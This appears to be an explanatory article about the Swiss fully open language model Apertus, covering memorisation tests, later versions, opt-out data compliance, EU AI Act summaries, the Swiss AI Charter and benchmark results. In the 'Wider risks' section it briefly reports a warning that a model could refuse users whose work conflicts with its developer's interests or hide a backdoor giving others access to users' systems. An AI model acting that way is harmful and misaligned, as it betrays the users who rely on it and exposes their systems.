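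The main score, Rouge-L, is the share of the original's tokens that appear in the output in the same order, even if other tokens come between them. Unrelated texts also overlap a little, so even they score above zero. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages that were not in its training data and 0.188 on passages that appeared there 128 times. The longest unbroken match grew only from about five tokens to about six or seven.

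These figures came from always choosing the most probable next token, which often made the model repeat itself. A model stuck in a loop would score low even if it had memorised the text, so the group reran the test with random sampling. This produced normally varied text, and the scores stayed just as low (0.175 and 0.180). This is strong evidence that repeated exposure to a text did not by itself lead to recitation, although there was no 70-billion-parameter model without the Goldfish objective to compare with.

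There were some failures that the averages don't show, however. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, and all of them came from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many slightly different copies of these texts. One extra line break changes the hash, which moves the gaps. The Gutenberg passages have a line break roughly every 21 tokens, so nearly every 50-token window contains at least two, and a copy with different line breaks will have almost entirely different gaps.

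The model then learns from one copy what another leaves out. If two copies have independent gaps, only one token in 2,500 (2% of 2%) is missing from both, so a passage of 500 tokens would usually have no gap left.

So the protection is weakest for the texts that people copy most. The failures the group found were all in the public domain, but the mechanism does not depend on copyright status. Song lyrics or a much-quoted news article could evade the protection in the same way if they appear on enough sites that have not opted out. The group also found high scores for tables and recipe lists, which it attributed to the model learning a template.

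In slides from April 2026, Schlag listed "no memorisation" among the features of Apertus 1.0, and he repeated the claim in May. It is too strong, because his own project had documented 22 cases of memorisation. The phrase in the technical report's abstract, "strongly suppressing verbatim recall", fits the results much better. The tests also covered only verbatim or near-verbatim text, and only the models before post-training.

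### Apertus 1.5 and the wait for 2.0

CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. Jaggi described it as an extension of the first release rather than an entirely new model. The group continued pretraining from version 1.0. The 70-billion model received 2 trillion more tokens, according to *Apertus 1.5*, a review by the Zurich digital agency Liip. The smaller model received 4 trillion more, according to *Apertus v1.5 8B Text*, a text-only edition of that model.

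The new version accepts images and audio as well as text, although Liip describes the audio input as experimental. Users can switch on a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. The maximum context length rose fourfold to 262,144 tokens, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's official model description, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The group also worked to improve how well the model follows instructions and uses external tools, both weak spots of version 1.0. It had also recently introduced Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models for limited hardware.

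Version 2.0 is planned as a new model. In May 2026, Schlag expected it to arrive "later this year" and to be up to ten times as large as version 1.0 but no more expensive to run. In an interview with the IT company ti&m before the July release, Jaggi explained that this could work because the next model would be a mixture of experts. He expected it towards the end of the year.

That date has since slipped. According to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), published on 2 September, the official roadmap puts Apertus 2.0 in 2027. On 20 November, version 1.5 was still the newest model on the project's home page.

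## His public case for transparent, data-compliant models, and its critics

Schlag argues for models like Apertus in papers, talks and interviews. In slides for an April 2026 talk, he described current AI development as undemocratic, untrustworthy and unrepresentative.

He uses "undemocratic" to mean that a few private companies, mostly American and Chinese, control the technology. Whoever trains a model decides its values and what it refuses to do, and whoever runs it can read every query. "Untrustworthy" refers mainly to training data, which most developers keep secret, so outsiders can't reproduce the models or check Schlag's charge that developers use illegal data. "Unrepresentative" refers to the languages and cultures that most models, especially open-weight ones, neglect.

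Schlag's remedy is for public institutions to build their own models. That would let them set their own research priorities and train people who understand the technology. He quoted Richard Feynman's line "What I cannot create, I do not understand" in his May slides.

Only part of this argument requires a fully open model, since running an open-weight model privately is enough to keep queries away from outside companies. Apertus differs from a model like Alibaba's Qwen in its published training data and in who chose its values.

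Schlag also thinks public institutions can keep up. In an interview for *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review of ChatGPT's first three years by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, he said these institutions mostly lack computing power, not expertise. He estimated that open projects trail closed models by about six months, and pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 had caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months. But DeepSeek is a company with open-weight models, so its success is weak evidence of what a university can do with a fully open one. Jaggi told ti&m that fully open models are a few months behind the open-weight ones.

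### Wider risks

In the same interview, Schlag said that Chinese models tend to portray China positively, and that he expects political slant in models to increase. He also said that a model could refuse to help a user whose work conflicts with the interests of its developer or the developer's home country, or could contain a hidden backdoor that gives others access to the user's system. He gave no actual cases of either.

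He was less worried about energy. He said that Alps at full load uses about as much power as two trains going through the Gotthard tunnel at full speed.

The slides and interviews contain very little about the risks that many AI safety researchers worry about most, such as humans losing control of AI systems or people using them to make weapons. In the Apertus technical report, however, Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the models may produce false or toxic text and that nobody should deploy them without extensive further testing.

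### What respecting opt-outs costs

Schlag told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that Apertus performs about as well as Meta's Llama model of similar size without using unlawful data. He said this was perhaps a little harder, but that the difficulty wasn't decisive. He is the last author of a study that tested part of this claim before Apertus came out.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They made a second version without pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which had 8% fewer tokens. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on each version, and they call the difference in performance the data compliance gap.

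On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8% and the other 42.5%. The group also trained a model without any pages from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and it scored 42.6%. The data restrictions did not measurably lower scores on these tests.

The tests were not very sensitive, though. The compliant model's lead came entirely from Winogrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. Without it, the compliant model would have been about 0.3 points behind. On some of the other tests, both models did little or no better than guessing, so those tests could not have shown much loss of knowledge. The models scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 32% on MMLU, a broad exam with four.

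Each model was also trained on 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of either collection. The comparison therefore measured the effect of a different mix of text, but not the effect of having less text. A developer that has already used all the good text it can find would face both effects.

Fan and colleagues did find some gaps. The compliant model was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false statements written to fool language models. Medicine showed the clearest effect. The group took partly trained compliant models and continued their training, either on compliant text alone or with blocked pages from one field added back in. The table gives the results for medical pages, in per cent:

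| Test and training text | 100 billion tokens in total | 1.7 trillion tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research), compliant only | 57.4 | 61.4 |
| PubMedQA, medical pages restored | 57.0 | 63.0 |
| Public health and science facts, compliant only | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| Public health and science facts, medical pages restored | 42.1 | 46.9 |

The benefit is clear only in the longer runs. Even there, adding mathematics and science pages instead raised the last score by 1.1 points, so some of the 2.4-point gain may be noise. Still, the pattern is consistent with a gap that grows as models learn more. Apertus 70B has almost fifty times as many weights as the model in the longest of these runs, and was trained on about nine times as many tokens. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap changes with scale and whether it will widen as more sites opt out.

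They also suggest that removing all the news made so little difference because other sites republish it. In the original collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a *New York Times* article. After filtering, 0.267% still did, about three quarters of the original share. This helps developers who want to respect opt-outs, but publishers can't keep their articles out of the training data just by blocking crawlers on their own sites.

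People outside the project tend to see data compliance as a bigger handicap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapts Apertus for Southeast Asia, told Swissinfo that doing without some data affects performance and general capabilities. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the EPFL professor Marcel Salathé (2026) called Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world but said it could not be compared with commercial models, for both resource and legal reasons. Neither separated the effect of opt-outs from the effect of having less money and hardware.

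### Compliance with the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (including opt-outs), and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements unless they pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

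The summary must follow an official template and is meant to help authors and others enforce their rights. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Models already on the market when the duty took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

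Both sets of Schlag's slides include a table with a tick for Apertus under "EU AI Act Art 53 compliance" and crosses for Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and OpenAI's models. The crosses have some support, since in January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found no training-data summaries from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Google, Anthropic or xAI. But Meta released its Llama models before August 2025, so it still has time to publish summaries for them.

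Schlag told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that third parties had already classed Apertus as conforming to the Act, but he didn't name them. Blankvoort's group, from Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, assessed the Apertus 1.0 summary against 242 criteria and gave it 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness, the best marks of the five summaries it examined. The group recommended the summary as an example for other developers. However, it was grading how well the project had filled in a form and did not assess whether the model or its data was legal.

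The technical report also lists two legal advisers from the law firm Vischer, but as advisers to the project they were not independent assessors of it. The report describes the filtering as "designed to yield" models that comply with the Act's data provisions, which is a more careful claim than Schlag's tick. No assessment of Apertus by the AI Office or a court seems to be public.

The summary for version 1.5 did much worse. In August 2026, *Apertus v1.5*, by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave it 54.2% for transparency and 61.0% for usefulness. Nearly all of the drop came from one section, where the project had ticked a box saying it used web crawlers but gave none of the details the template then calls for. Otherwise the lab found the document about as good as the first one.

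That document, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), also shows a weakness in the opt-out filter. The new training data runs to April 2026, but the project reused its list of opt-outs from January 2025, so it did not apply later opt-outs to older pages. Outsiders can spot this only because the project publishes these details, which supports Schlag's case for transparency.

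Some work on personal data is also unfinished. According to the model card for version 1.0, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509*, people can request the removal of their data, but the filter that will apply these requests to the model's output is not available yet, and users should check back for it.

The project has changed how it advertises compliance. In June 2026 its home page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, had a section headed "Compliant at Scale" that described Apertus as "Built to meet EU AI Act requirements". By November the section on the new home page, *Open weights, open data, open science*, was headed "Responsible at Scale". It still mentioned opt-outs, personal data and memorisation, but no longer the AI Act, and the page gave no reason for the change.

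### The Swiss AI Charter

The Apertus group has to choose its models' values, just as foreign developers do. It set them out in the Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles cover matters such as sustainability, personal autonomy and human agency. In *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier explain that the group wanted to reflect Swiss civic traditions, which the group summarises as direct democracy, privacy protection and collective decision-making. Both writers campaign for publicly run AI, and they had interviewed Schlag the previous November.

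During post-training, Apertus answers questions on controversial subjects, and another AI model scores each answer by how well it follows the Charter. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method resembles Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model also learns from a written set of principles. Schlag told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that the Charter overlaps somewhat with Anthropic's principles but takes a more neutral perspective and suits current models better.

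No human rates the answers directly. Schlag described the judges as "a diversity of strong open-weight AI models", but Sanders and Schneier name only one for version 1.0, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Using it is in tension with his warnings about Chinese models. The Charter sets the criteria, but the judge still has to interpret what, say, respect for autonomy means in a particular answer. A model with undisclosed training data therefore helped to shape Apertus's values, though this doesn't prove that Apertus picked up a political slant.

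The group surveyed about 140 Swiss residents on the Charter's principles and found 97% agreement on average. Such high agreement is unsurprising because most people will agree with general principles such as protecting privacy. Disagreements start when two principles conflict or when someone has to apply them to a real question. The initiative has said it wants a broader democratic process for later versions.

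Sanders and Schneier would like more political oversight. Public money pays for Apertus, and its developers want public administrations to use it, yet the project is deliberately independent of Swiss political institutions because the researchers want to control their own decisions and avoid the complications of political input. Sanders and Schneier point out that citizens expect more say over a public electricity or water company. The researchers have a reasonable case, since a government that could rewrite the Charter could also influence the model's answers about the government. But their approach leaves a small group of academics choosing the values, which is a milder version of what Schlag objects to in companies.

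Sanders and Schneier also object that an opt-out lets authors refuse but doesn't pay those who take part. Commercial developers have begun to buy licences for some of their training data. If public projects don't, they argue, those projects may fall further behind in the quality and quantity of their data, and also fail to share the value of the model with the people whose work went into it. According to its summary for version 1.5, the project bought no licences from rightsholders.

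### Complaints, tests and benchmarks

Weeks after the release, some users were calling Apertus "unusable", according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The Nuremberg professor Christian Winkler tested the 70-billion-parameter version for the technology site heise and reported mixed results in *Apertus tested*. The model gave the wrong founding year for heise's publishing house and miscounted the e's in "strawberry" as two, but it explained a search algorithm in excellent French, with a working program.

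The results for small languages matter more, since they are central to Schlag's case. Apertus translated a paragraph into Romansh well, but did not recognise that a simple question in Romansh was in a real language. In Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, it kept repeating the same sentences. These were only a few prompts, but they illustrate the difference between including a language in the training data and being able to use it. Schlag makes the same distinction in his slides, which list over 1,000 languages in the data and conversation in "dozens".

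Apertus 70B scored 69.6% on MMLU and 78.1% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text. Sanders and Schneier put these scores about 8% below those of OLMo 2, which has less than half as many weights. The best closed models in their comparison scored above 92% on MMLU and above 95% on HellaSwag. Sanders and Schneier judged Apertus closer to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022.

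Apertus scored lower than OLMo 2, which is also fully open, so publishing the data can't explain the gap. Stricter filtering could be part of the reason. But Apertus was also trained on far more non-English text, which does little to raise scores on English tests, and the larger Apertus model probably had too low a learning rate.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, an AI company in Ticino, estimated that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out, four times the lag Schlag gave for open projects in general. Artificialy works extensively with Apertus, so it has little reason to exaggerate the gap. Version 1.5 narrowed the gap, but Swissinfo reported that the 70-billion-parameter model was still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

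Liip tested Apertus 1.5 in ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for questions about the city of Zurich. The answers were more useful than before and more likely to state that information was missing. But the model still did worse than commercial models on Liip's most important criterion, whether the sources support every part of an answer. It got Zurich's population wrong, partly because the search software had not given it the latest figures. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

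Defenders of Apertus reply that it was never meant to compete with ChatGPT. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, describes it as a foundation that companies, institutions and researchers can adapt. According to Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model*, Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, blamed the confusion on websites that had turned Apertus into a chatbot. He conceded that Apertus can't match the large companies' models in size or data.

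This is a good answer to people who expected a finished product, but a weaker one to the benchmark results, because companies can also adapt Qwen or Llama, and a stronger model is usually a better starting point. Schlag gave a more practical reply to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, saying that most businesses don't need research-level knowledge and want something good enough that is as cheap as possible.

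### Who uses Apertus

The canton of Ticino has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, since it handles personal documents in many languages and can't share them freely. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for such work, especially between Switzerland's four national languages. Jaggi told ti&m that the Federal Supreme Court and the City of Zurich were running pilots, although the web address he gave for Zurich's is that of Liip's ZüriCityGPT.

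Downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face rose from 1.8 million at the end of 2025 to over four million by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one organisation can download a model many times and many people download models only to try them. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 modified versions. The real numbers may be higher, because users don't have to tell the project about their work.

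Some of these users chose Apertus for the reasons Schlag gives. Teo told Swissinfo that AI Singapore picked it for a version of its SEA-LION model because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. Current AI uses it for a public-interest chatbot. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* reports that Current AI selected it after an independent evaluation of models' data sources, openness, governance and performance across languages.
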